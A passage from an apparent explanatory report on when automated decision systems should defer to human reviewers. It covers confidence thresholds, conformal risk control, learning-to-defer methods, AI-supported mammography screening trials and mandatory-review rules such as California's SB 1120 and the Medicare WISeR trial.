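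Both mistakes had scores below 0.60, and all 223 images between 0.60 and 0.90 were classified correctly. With a threshold of 0.60, a person would have had to review only 14 images, and the 256 automatic decisions would have contained no errors. That gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate, assuming the threshold was chosen without seeing these results. However, a factory would have picked 0.60 after seeing where the mistakes were. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya chose 0.90 during development as a conservative setting, without a systematic search. They recommend resetting the threshold on representative data before any production use, for which steelmakers would need new images.

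### Trying several thresholds on the same data

Testing several thresholds and picking the best-looking one raises the chance of choosing one that exceeds the error limit, even when the operator has plenty of data. Suppose the office tests 20 thresholds whose true error rates are all slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The actual chance is lower because the tests share most of their cases, but it is still above 5%.

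One correction is to divide the permitted 5% among the 20 tests, so that each threshold has at most a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. The office would then need 597 automatic cases with no errors, instead of 299, to support a 1% limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, uses a binary search to reduce the number of thresholds it tests. It sorts the validation cases by score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the limit, it next tries a lower threshold, which automates more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each test halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases need only 13 tests, and the method divides the permitted chance of failure among them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% certainty. The chosen threshold automated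 78.6% of the test pictures, and 0.92% of the automated decisions were wrong. With a limit of 5%, the share automated rose to 96%.

*Learn then Test* (2021) treats choosing a threshold as a set of hypothesis tests, one for each candidate, and allows any valid correction for the number of tests. A particularly efficient version tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses this version to select patients with a low predicted risk. The search starts at a strict threshold and moves to progressively looser ones, stopping just before the first whose upper bound exceeds the limit. If the first threshold fails, the method selects no patients.

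This version can use the full 5% at every step. The search can end on an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one wrongly passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The guarantee holds only if the analyst tests the thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, even if a later threshold might do better.

Brom and Weigang compared these methods in 190 evaluations. For each, they drew many validation samples, let every method choose a threshold, and checked the result against the full set of cases. The simplest method takes the lowest threshold whose observed accuracy reaches the target. In 147 of the 190 evaluations, it missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples. Where the target was demanding enough to matter, it often failed about half the time, because it stops as soon as the observed accuracy reaches the target, when the true accuracy is as likely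 to be just below the target as just above it. Fixed-order testing met the 5% standard in all 190 evaluations.

The safer methods automate fewer cases, and how many fewer depends on the model. With a 99% accuracy target and 1,000 validation cases, Jev decided 848 of every 1,000 Portuguese requests under the simple method but only 338 under fixed-order testing. For a version of Laya trained on similar requests, the figures were 953 and 851. Selection with guaranteed risk was stricter still, and automated about one in 1,000 English requests for two of the models. An operator that gets such a result may only need more data.

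More labelled cases can reduce both referrals and the danger of a bad threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev to assess answers and passed the uncertain ones to GPT-6, a larger model, rather than to a person. When the number of labelled cases rose from 96 to 384, the median share passed on fell from 32% to 13% and the measured risk fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

### Conformal risk control

An operator may be content with a guarantee that holds on average. Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provides one with a simple adjustment. If every case has a loss of 0 or 1, the operator takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

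(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of validation cases, k the number with a loss of 1, and α the limit. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a bad one. With 1,000 validation cases and a limit of 1%, k may be at most nine.

The average covers all the validation samples the operator might have drawn, and the one it did draw may be unlucky. In one of the paper's experiments, software that outlined polyps in images of the gut was meant to miss no more than 10% of their area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A regulator who wants to know that a particular hospital's threshold is safe should ask for one of the methods with a stated probability of failure.

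The method also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss. Wrong automatic decisions as a share of all cases meet this requirement, because raising the threshold never adds any. The error rate among automatic decisions may not, because raising the threshold also reduces the number of automatic decisions, so the rate can rise, as it does in Doku's inversion zones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail almost completely when this requirement is not met.

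If the benefits office automates the highest two bands, it makes 90 wrong automatic decisions. That is 0.9% of all 10,000 applications but 1.13% of the 8,000 automatic decisions, so the same threshold meets a 1% limit by the first measure and misses it by the second. The office's rules therefore have to state which denominator the limit uses.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to the automatic error rate. It depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is added to or removed from the sample. Let K be the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking of scores. The guaranteed limit is then looser than α by

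2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1)

where E[K] is the average value of K. With 1,000 cases, a 1% limit and an average K of 1, the allowance is about 0.2 percentage points. With an average K of 5 it is a full percentage point, and the office could promise only 2%. K should be small if the scores rank the cases well. The operator can estimate it by resampling its own data, though the guarantee is then only as good as the estimate.

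### When new cases differ from the old ones

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the validation cases. Selection with guaranteed risk requires cases to be drawn independently from one unchanging population. Conformal risk control requires the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, meaning that changing the order of the combined old and new cases would make no statistical difference. A new application form or a change in how holiday pay is treated can break either assumption, and this cannot be detected from the old cases alone.

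Brom and Weigang set a threshold for 95% accuracy using Jev's answers to English requests, then applied it to 51 other combinations of language and region. It met the target in eight. Ordinary typing errors also caused a threshold set on clean text to miss its target. On about 6,000 new requests from outside the original data, even the methods with statistical bounds met the target in only four of six cases. In the steel prototype, mild blur, noise and changes of brightness cut accuracy from 99% to 88%, and stronger ones cut it to below 40%.

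Resetting the threshold regularly is part of the answer. In Brom and Weigang's simulations of gradual change, resetting it in every period met the target most often when the model was getting worse. Each reset needs new cases with known answers, so the office would have to keep checking a random sample of its automatic decisions. Files already reviewed can't replace this sample because they come mostly from the low-confidence bands.

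The validation cases must also be independent of each other. If 300 files come from employees of the same company and use the same payslip template, the system may read all of them correctly for the same reason. Lonkar warns that counting such files as 300 separate trials can badly understate the uncertainty. The office could draw its sample from many employers, or treat each employer as a single unit in the calculation.

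### Separate thresholds for grants, refusals and groups

So far we have assumed that a wrong grant and a wrong refusal cost the same. Suppose instead that a wrong refusal costs 4,000 euros and a wrong grant 500, while a review still costs 20. Let q be the probability that the applicant is entitled to support. If reviewers make no mistakes, the office should refuse automatically only if q is at most 20/4,000, or 0.5%, and grant automatically only if q is at least 1 − 20/500, or 96%, with all cases in between going to reviewers.

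Muric and Minton analyse this two-threshold arrangement, assuming perfect reviewers and well-calibrated scores. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a limited review budget is best spent on the cases with scores closest to 50%. If one kind is more harmful, the range of scores to review shifts to one side.

Reviewer errors narrow the range of cases worth reviewing. If reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of entitled applicants and wrongly grant support to 3% of the others, the lower threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.9% and the upper one falls from 96% to 77%. For an applicant with an 80% chance of being entitled, granting the claim automatically has an expected cost of 100 euros. Review has an expected cost of 119 euros, mostly because the reviewer might wrongly refuse the claim. These figures depend on the invented costs, but they show why an operator should record the two kinds of reviewer error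 separately.

A single threshold can also fail almost entirely on a rare category. Singh and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets, including credit card fraud and truck failures, using conformal prediction. This technique gives each case a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contained both answers or neither, the case went to a person. When one category is rare, a method can reach 90% overall by including the right answer for 96% of common cases and less than 1% of rare ones. Calculating a separate threshold for each category raised the rate for the rare category by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

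Even this guarantee limits only the share of entitled applicants whose set leaves out "grant". An office may instead want to limit the share of automatic refusals that are wrong, and the two figures can differ greatly when few applicants are entitled or nearly all are.

Every additional threshold needs its own evidence. To support a 1% error limit for self-employed applicants, the office needs about 300 automatic decisions about self-employed people without an error. If this group makes up a tenth of its automatic decisions, a random sample would need about 3,000 decisions to include that many. Drawing extra files from the group would mean reviewing fewer files overall. The fraud dataset in Singh and colleagues' study has 284,807 transactions but only about 500 frauds, which the researchers had to divide between training and testing.

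The same applies to types of error. Lonkar proposes setting separate limits for errors in amounts, identifiers, plus and minus signs and other critical facts, and letting a system decide alone only once it meets all of them. A good average cannot make up for a bad result on amounts. But four 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all four hold. If the office divides the permitted 5% risk of a wrong bound equally among the four limits, the error-free sample it needs for each 1% limit rises from about 300 cases to about 440.

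### Testing the threshold with the reviewers included

An operator can also set its target for all decisions, automatic and reviewed. The share of correct decisions is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is coverage, a the accuracy of the automatic decisions and h the accuracy of the reviewed ones. For the benefits office with independent reviewers, this gives 0.80 × 98.9% + 0.20 × 97%, or 98.5%. With reviewers who catch 40% of the system's errors, h falls to 89.2% and the total to 96.9%.

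In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was a lower confidence bound of at least 76% on overall accuracy. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

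Other systems failed in ways that their accuracy would not have predicted. GLM-5.2 needed review in only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2%, just above the target, but it did not qualify because the lower bound on its score was 3.7 points lower, which was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold between them met the requirements on the first half, so it could qualify only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend aiming above the target when choosing the threshold. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds chosen with a margin of five percentage points passed the second test, compared with 46% of those chosen without a margin.

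No clinician reviewed the deferred cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, which meant that no system could exceed 90% overall, however many cases it deferred. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each threshold would still qualify, which a hospital could compare with the accuracy of its own staff. It would have to test them on deferred cases, since these may be harder than average and reviewers may do worse on them than on ordinary audits.

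## Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

A confidence threshold sends a file to a reviewer because the software may get it wrong, but the reviewer may find the same file just as hard. The cost rule accounted for reviewers' mistakes only by applying an average error rate to every file, 3% in the benefits office. Methods known as learning to defer estimate how likely the software and the reviewer each are to be right on a given file, and use both estimates to decide who gets it.

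### The deferral rule

Let p be the system's chance of being right on a case and h the reviewer's. If reviews cost nothing and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever h is at least as high as p, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). Reviews do take time, however, and *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) therefore charges each deferral for the expert's mistakes plus a fixed fee. With C as the cost of a review and L as the cost of a wrong decision, the office should defer when

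(h − p)L > C

At 20 euros for a review and 1,000 for a mistake, the reviewer has to be more than two percentage points likelier to be right. Here are two invented files on which this rule and the 0.90 threshold disagree:

| File | System right (p) | Reviewer right (h) | Threshold of 0.90 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed decorator with patchy accounts | 0.88 | 0.80 | Review | Automate |
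| Employee whose tax record and payslips conflict | 0.93 | 0.99 | Automate | Review |

Under both rules, a person reviews one of the two files. The threshold rule selects the decorator's file, on which the reviewer does worse than the software, and the expected cost of the two files is 290 euros. Reviewing the employee's file instead, as the deferral rule does, lowers the expected cost to 150 euros.

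The reviewer does better on the employee's file because she can ring the employer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives a medical example, in which a doctor has the patient's records while the software has only the X-ray. The estimate of h has to describe the decision that the review actually produces. If the reviewer sees the recommendation first and usually approves it, h will be close to p, and the review will add cost but little accuracy.

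### How a system learns when to defer

Chow's rule gave every refusal the same penalty, whatever happened to the case afterwards. According to Mou and colleagues, Madras and colleagues (2018) modelled what happens after a refusal, and showed that allowing for the person's strengths and biases can make decisions more accurate and fairer than a fixed rule for refusing. Mozannar and Sontag then gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer. The training data must include a sample of the person's decisions.

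Training such a pair directly is difficult because a final decision is either right or wrong, which gives the training algorithm no gradual improvement to follow. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers. Each training case raises the score of the correct answer, and also that of "defer" if the person got the case right. With enough data, the scores settle in proportion to each answer's probability of being correct and, for "defer", the person's probability of being right.

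Suppose the probabilities for a file are 0.60 for "refuse" and 0.40 for "grant", and the reviewer is right on such files 90% of the time. Dividing 0.60, 0.40 and 0.90 by their sum, 1.90, gives scores of 0.32 for "refuse", 0.21 for "grant" and 0.47 for "defer", so the file goes to the reviewer. If she were right only half the time, "refuse" would score highest and the system would decide. The trained system therefore follows the rule of comparing h with p, a property mathematicians call consistency.

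*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) later described a method for choosing among several reviewers. It sends each deferred case to the expert with the lowest expected loss, so the decorator's accounts might go to a caseworker who knows self-employment well. CoDoC, a system described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, applied deferral to medical scans and learned from past cases when to rely on the AI's reading and when to defer to a clinician.

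Recent research takes into account that a reviewer's reliability can change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of cancer-free scans they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their method uses the time and the person's recent record to decide whether the person or the machine handles each case. They tested it on an image-sorting task with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as it had for three real people. For one, whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the combined accuracy of person and machine rose from 90.4% with ordinary deferral to 93.7% with their method. When the researchers used the three people's actual answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

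Most of the improvement came from the time pattern learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. The medical part of the study used a simulated radiologist with deliberately exaggerated fatigue, and Mou and colleagues say the method needs testing with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

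### The records it needs

The office can estimate h only from past decisions whose right answer it has since established. If a reviewer is right about 90% of the time on one kind of file, the office needs roughly 140 checked decisions to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. For 20 reviewers and 10 kinds of file, it needs about 28,000. At 2,000 reviews a month, that would take 14 months even if the office checked every review. It is more realistic to start by pooling the reviewers and estimating one rate for each kind of file, which takes about 1,400 checked decisions but cannot show which reviewers are better at which kinds of file.

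A new caseworker has no record of past decisions, and a change in the holiday pay rules can make an experienced colleague's record misleading. The office can use the pooled figures until it has enough new decisions to retrain the router. Mou and colleagues also point to work by Tailor and colleagues (2024) on routers that adapt to people whose decisions were not in their training data.

Once the rule is in use, the office sees reviewers' results only on the files it sends them. If the router has learned that reviewers do badly on self-employed applicants, it stops sending them those files, and the office never finds out if a training course later helps. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases to reviewers just to gather feedback.

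Mou and colleagues also warn that managers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and want the records used only for routing. A low estimate of someone's reliability gives the system more cases to decide, which reduces human oversight just when the system itself may be wrong, so they want experts to keep the power to override it.

### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

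Starting with the lowest scores makes sense if reviewers are equally accurate on every file and every mistake costs the same. Otherwise, an office that can review only B files should rank them by expected benefit,

(h − p)L − C

and review the top B, stopping sooner if the benefit falls to zero. Suppose four files are waiting and there is time for two:

| File | p | h | Cost of a mistake | Benefit of review |
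|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency housing payment | 0.94 | 0.98 | 5,000 | 180 |
| Conflicting income records | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Incomplete accounts | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Change of address | 0.70 | 0.99 | 100 | 9 |

Sending reviewers the two files with the lowest scores would give them the incomplete accounts and the change of address, for a total benefit of 39 euros. Sending the two files with the largest benefit would give them the other two, for a total of 280 euros.

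Files arrive one at a time, so the office cannot wait until the end of the month to rank them. It can use past months' files to find the minimum benefit that would have filled the available review places, then review any new file above that level. The office first sets aside places for files that a rule reserves for a person.

If the minimum is too low, a queue builds up. Suppose reviewers clear 100 files a day but the router sends them 120. After 20 working days, 400 files are queued, and a new one waits four days for a reviewer. If each day's delay costs the applicant 15 euros, the wait adds 60 euros to the cost of each review. Reviewing the incomplete accounts is then no longer worthwhile, even though the system has a 40% chance of getting each one wrong. Raising the minimum early, so that only 100 files a day qualify, would avoid the delay and give up only the 20 least valuable reviews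 each day.

A manager may prefer to clear the queue by telling reviewers to work faster. If that lowers their accuracy by four percentage points, reviewing the emergency payment loses 20 euros instead of gaining 180, because the reviewer is no more accurate than the system. Haste loses the most money on this file because a mistake on it costs more than on any of the other three. Mou and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that accounts for this effect by treating a reviewer's accuracy as a function of the work already done.

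### More readers for riskier mammograms

Breast screening has produced the best field evidence on routing, although its routing rules are simpler than learned deferral. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the Swedish MASAI trial routed mammograms. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read each scan scoring 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The routing rule used the estimated risk of cancer and did not estimate how well a radiologist would read a particular scan.

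The rule largely determines how many readings are saved. If a tenth of scans get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer. In the trial's interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the comparison group (46,345 against 83,231). In earlier retrospective studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so the second readings went to the group of scans with most of the cancers. The first reader was still needed to find the remaining tenth or so of cancers.

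The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| Measure | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

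Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. This difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

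The trial tested several measures together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from routing. Radiologists saw the risk score for every scan, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists also had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

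A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that halving the number of screening readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. A screening mammogram takes them 30 to 60 seconds to read, and they have many other duties.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A programme saves more work if the software clears the low-risk scans by itself. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial of 31,301 women in Spain that did this and left radiologists with about a third of the scans. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls for further tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more women per 1,000. The detection rate does not count cancers the software missed in scans no radiologist read, so the number of interval cancers among the women it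 cleared matters more for safety.

In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. By the study's calculation, if nobody had read those scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

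*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) found larger and more precisely estimated gains in detection in non-randomised studies than in trials, which is what such differences would produce. It concludes that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. It also found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a new programme should test the software on its own scans first. The review covers work published up to the end of 2025, before MASAI's results on interval cancers.

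With chest X-rays, the difficulty is clearing enough scans to be useful. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which software caught more than 99% of abnormal scans but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Radiologists would still have to read every scan the software did not clear. UK rules currently require a person to sign off every report.

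Clearing the normal scans would also leave radiologists with a list made up mostly of difficult ones. Nash and colleagues expect this to be more tiring, and they worry that radiologists would lose their sense of what normal looks like. An estimate of h from the old mix of scans might then be too high. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random selection of the scans that the software has called normal, which would keep them in practice and reveal some of the software's mistakes.

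### Testing the human path as well

A router can send the right case to a person and still gain nothing if the person makes the wrong decision. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a retrospective study of 45,602 women at two London centres. Google's software replaced the second of two readers. When it disagreed with the first reader, a pair of readers reviewed the scan again and made the decision, a step known as arbitration. One centre also arbitrated recalls on which both readers agreed.

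Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the software's apparent advantage. The arbitrators had good reason to overrule the software often, and doing so raised the AI group's specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. Of the 84 cancers with a known location that they wrongly dismissed, the software had marked the wrong place in 36 but had marked only the cancer in another 24.

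Arbitration increased by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other, which offset part of the time saved. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Staffing had a similar effect in Scotland. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of using AI on the scans of 10,889 women there. In the live part, two radiologists read each scan as usual, and people then reviewed 1,345 scans that only the software had flagged. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. The researchers also simulated letting the software replace the second reader when both it and the first reader classed a scan as clear. Combining this with the extra review would cut human readings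 by 31% if one person did each arbitration, but by only 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read just as well under the new arrangement, which only a live test could confirm.

READY, the evaluation method behind the clinical audit tests by Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, evaluates the software, the routing rule and the reviewers as one system. The operator looks for the cheapest routing rule that meets its target. If that rule fails on new cases, the operator must not adjust it and retest it on those cases. When reviewers have actually decided the deferred cases, each final decision counts as right or wrong, whoever made it.

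The published test only assumed that reviewers would be 90% accurate, and at the 76% target this assumption mattered much more for some AI systems than for others:

| System | Share sent to review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% |

A hospital whose clinicians were right on 80% of deferred cases could use GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 5 with these thresholds, but GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail and GPT-5.6-Luna would fail by a wide margin. Across all 16 systems, a system's accuracy without review was almost unrelated to how well its confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones (correlation −0.12).

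The test applied a single confidence threshold to all of a system's answers instead of trying learned deferral, and it treated reviewers as equally accurate on every deferred case. It also covered only reviews done after the AI has finished. If a clinician can correct a laboratory value halfway through, the AI's later steps may change, so the operator has to rerun the cases with the clinician taking part.

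If only the reviewers' accuracy or the target changes after approval, the operator can recalculate the result from the stored runs, but a new AI model has to go through the whole test again. The benefits office could apply the same method by having its caseworkers decide every deferred file in the test, at their normal pace and on their usual screens. If half of the caseworkers later left, the office would have to measure their replacements' accuracy before relying on the old result.

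## Cases a person must decide whatever the score

A confidence score doesn't measure what a mistake would do to the applicant, and it can't reflect facts that are missing from the file. The benefits office could raise its threshold to 0.99 and still automatically refuse a family that was entitled to support. Operators therefore add rules that send certain cases to mandatory review, which is human review that staff cannot skip. These rules should draw on information the model did not produce, because otherwise a single misreading can make the score wrong and also stop the rule from sending the case to a person.

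### Triggers other than the score

The simplest rule is to send a person every decision with high stakes. The office might send a reviewer every decision that ends a household's rent support and every payment above 5,000 euros. A fixed limit is easy to audit, but it may depend on the software reading the amount correctly. If the software reads 12,500 as 1,250, the payment falls below the limit and nobody checks it. Small amounts can also do serious harm to people with little money. A tenant who loses 200 euros a month can lose her flat, so the office should list types of decision as well as amounts.

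For irreversible outcomes, the test is whether the office could put the applicant back where she was if the error came to light a month later. Back pay can make up for a late payment, but it can't recover a flat that someone else has moved into. Operators may class a decision as reversible because the person can appeal, without asking how much harm will happen first. Cantwell, in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, describes such a case from WISeR, a US trial in which companies use AI to check planned treatments for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman, learned on March 4, 2026 that the trial had refused the injection his doctor recommended for severe back pain. Approval came on March 30. By then he had spent weeks unable to drive or leave the house. (Cantwell is a senator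 who opposes the trial.)

Other rules limit a system to its approved scope, such as certain age groups, scanner models or versions of a form. Software can check most of these conditions before the model runs, which is safer than relying on an unfamiliar input to get a low confidence score. If the office tested its system on last year's form, a person should decide every application on the new form until the office has tested that too. The EDPS wants systems to halt or change what they do in conditions they are not equipped for. But a written scope covers only the conditions that someone thought of. In one of the EDPS's examples, a Tesla in autopilot mode crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, even though a highway in daylight would pass most scope checks.

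A check for conflicting data needs a tolerance. With a limit of 10%, the cleaner's declared 900 euros against a recorded 1,150 would go to a person, but 900 against 920 would not. If the limit is too tight, reviewers spend their time on rounding differences. Comparing the inputs also misses errors the system makes later. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026) quotes an Oklahoma radiologist who had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet WISeR refused the request, citing numbness. A rule that compared the reason for each refusal with the record might have caught this.

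When data is missing, the easiest response is to send the file back. Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a request with an invalid patient number gets a "dismissal" without medical review. That is reasonable for a mistyped number, but an applicant whose former employer won't supply a payslip needs someone with the power to accept other proof.

The affected person, or a professional who knows them, may know something that no automatic check can detect, so a request from either should be enough to bring in a reviewer. In WISeR, a doctor who disagrees with a refusal can resubmit the request and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. This right begins only after a refusal, and people have to know about it and be able to use it. According to Cantwell, the vendor's portal in Washington State showed updates only to the employee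 who had submitted the request, so colleagues couldn't follow up when that person was away.

Random selection can find errors that nobody anticipated. If the office makes 8,000 automatic decisions each month and holds back 2% for a reviewer to decide, the reviewer will receive 160 files. At the 1.13% error rate calculated earlier, about two of them will contain a mistake each month, or 22 over a year. Software should draw the sample, because busy staff may choose the shortest files. The reviewers should not know which files are random checks, or they may read them with more or less care than usual.

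The same people review the files selected by these rules and the files that score below the threshold. If the rules add 1,500 files to the 2,000 below the threshold and the office hires nobody, the average time for each file falls by 43%, and the reviews triggered by the score get worse too.

### Software may approve, but only a person may refuse

Health insurers often require prior authorisation: a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Many of the rules for AI in this work let software approve a request by itself but require a qualified person to decide every refusal. Of the two thresholds discussed earlier, the one for automatic refusal is therefore zero, so the software cannot refuse a request alone, however low the applicant's chance of being entitled.

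California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, applies to health plans and disability insurers. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity, and only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine medical necessity. Read literally, the second rule could also cover approvals, so an insurer that automates them is relying on the narrower wording of the first. Decisions must also rest on the patient's own records, not solely on group data. West Hawaii Today's *California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) reports that insurers must answer standard requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and that the state can fine insurers that miss a deadline or misuse AI.

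WISeR has a similar rule at federal level. A company's software can approve a request that meets Medicare's criteria, but a clinician must review the request before the company refuses it. WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company handling the requests in each state. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections and skin substitutes for wounds. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

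#### The case for the rule

A wrong refusal harms one person, who may be ill or poor, while a wrong approval usually costs an insurer or a public budget money that it may be able to recover. The payer also saves money by refusing, but requiring a clinician to review each refusal makes refusing more expensive.

The rule is harder to justify on cost alone. Suppose the benefits office has 500 applications that look almost certain to fail, but one of the applicants is entitled. As before, a wrong refusal costs 4,000 euros, a wrong grant 500 and a review 20, and reviewers get 3% of files wrong.

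| | Software refuses all 500 | Reviewers decide all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong refusals | 1 | 0.03 |
| Expected wrong grants | 0 | 15 |
| Total cost (euros) | 4,000 | about 17,600 |

The office pays an extra 13,600 euros to prevent about one wrong refusal. But if the scores are too optimistic and ten of the 500 are entitled, automatic refusal costs 40,000 euros and review only 18,550. Review becomes cheaper once about 0.9% of the applicants are entitled, or four or five in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is lower, the office would need about 330 past refusals without a mistake. Until it has them, the rule has a cost argument as well as a moral one.

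WISeR refused Edgerly's injection, then approved it 26 days later after his doctor appealed. Cantwell doesn't explain the change, and the first request may have lacked a document, so the case doesn't prove that the software made an error. A single case also can't show how often refusals are reversed. But Medicare would not have paid for the injection if the first refusal had been final.

#### Refusal by delay

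A patient waiting two months for an answer is in the same position during that time as one whose request a clinician has refused. SB 1120 directly forbids AI tools to delay care. In WISeR, the protection depends on the companies meeting their deadlines, and many did not. The University of Washington's hospitals told Cantwell's office in April that answers took 15 to 20 days on average. Records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS mention one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes CMS letters to four of the six companies about problems in the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some of them for 23 days.

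The companies also have a financial reason to refuse requests, because CMS pays them a share of the savings. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports a share of up to 20%. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against this. A company gets one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and nothing for a refusal that is later overturned. CMS audits decisions and cuts payments for poor quality, but EFF found that a low score reduces them by only 5% to 10%.

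Virtix, the company reviewing requests in Washington State, refused more than it approved in the first three months, and CMS wrote to it about "denial patterns that raise questions". A high refusal rate could be justified for services that are often misused, and Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed. But if the company followed the rule, the numbness case suggests that an error can remain after a clinician's review.

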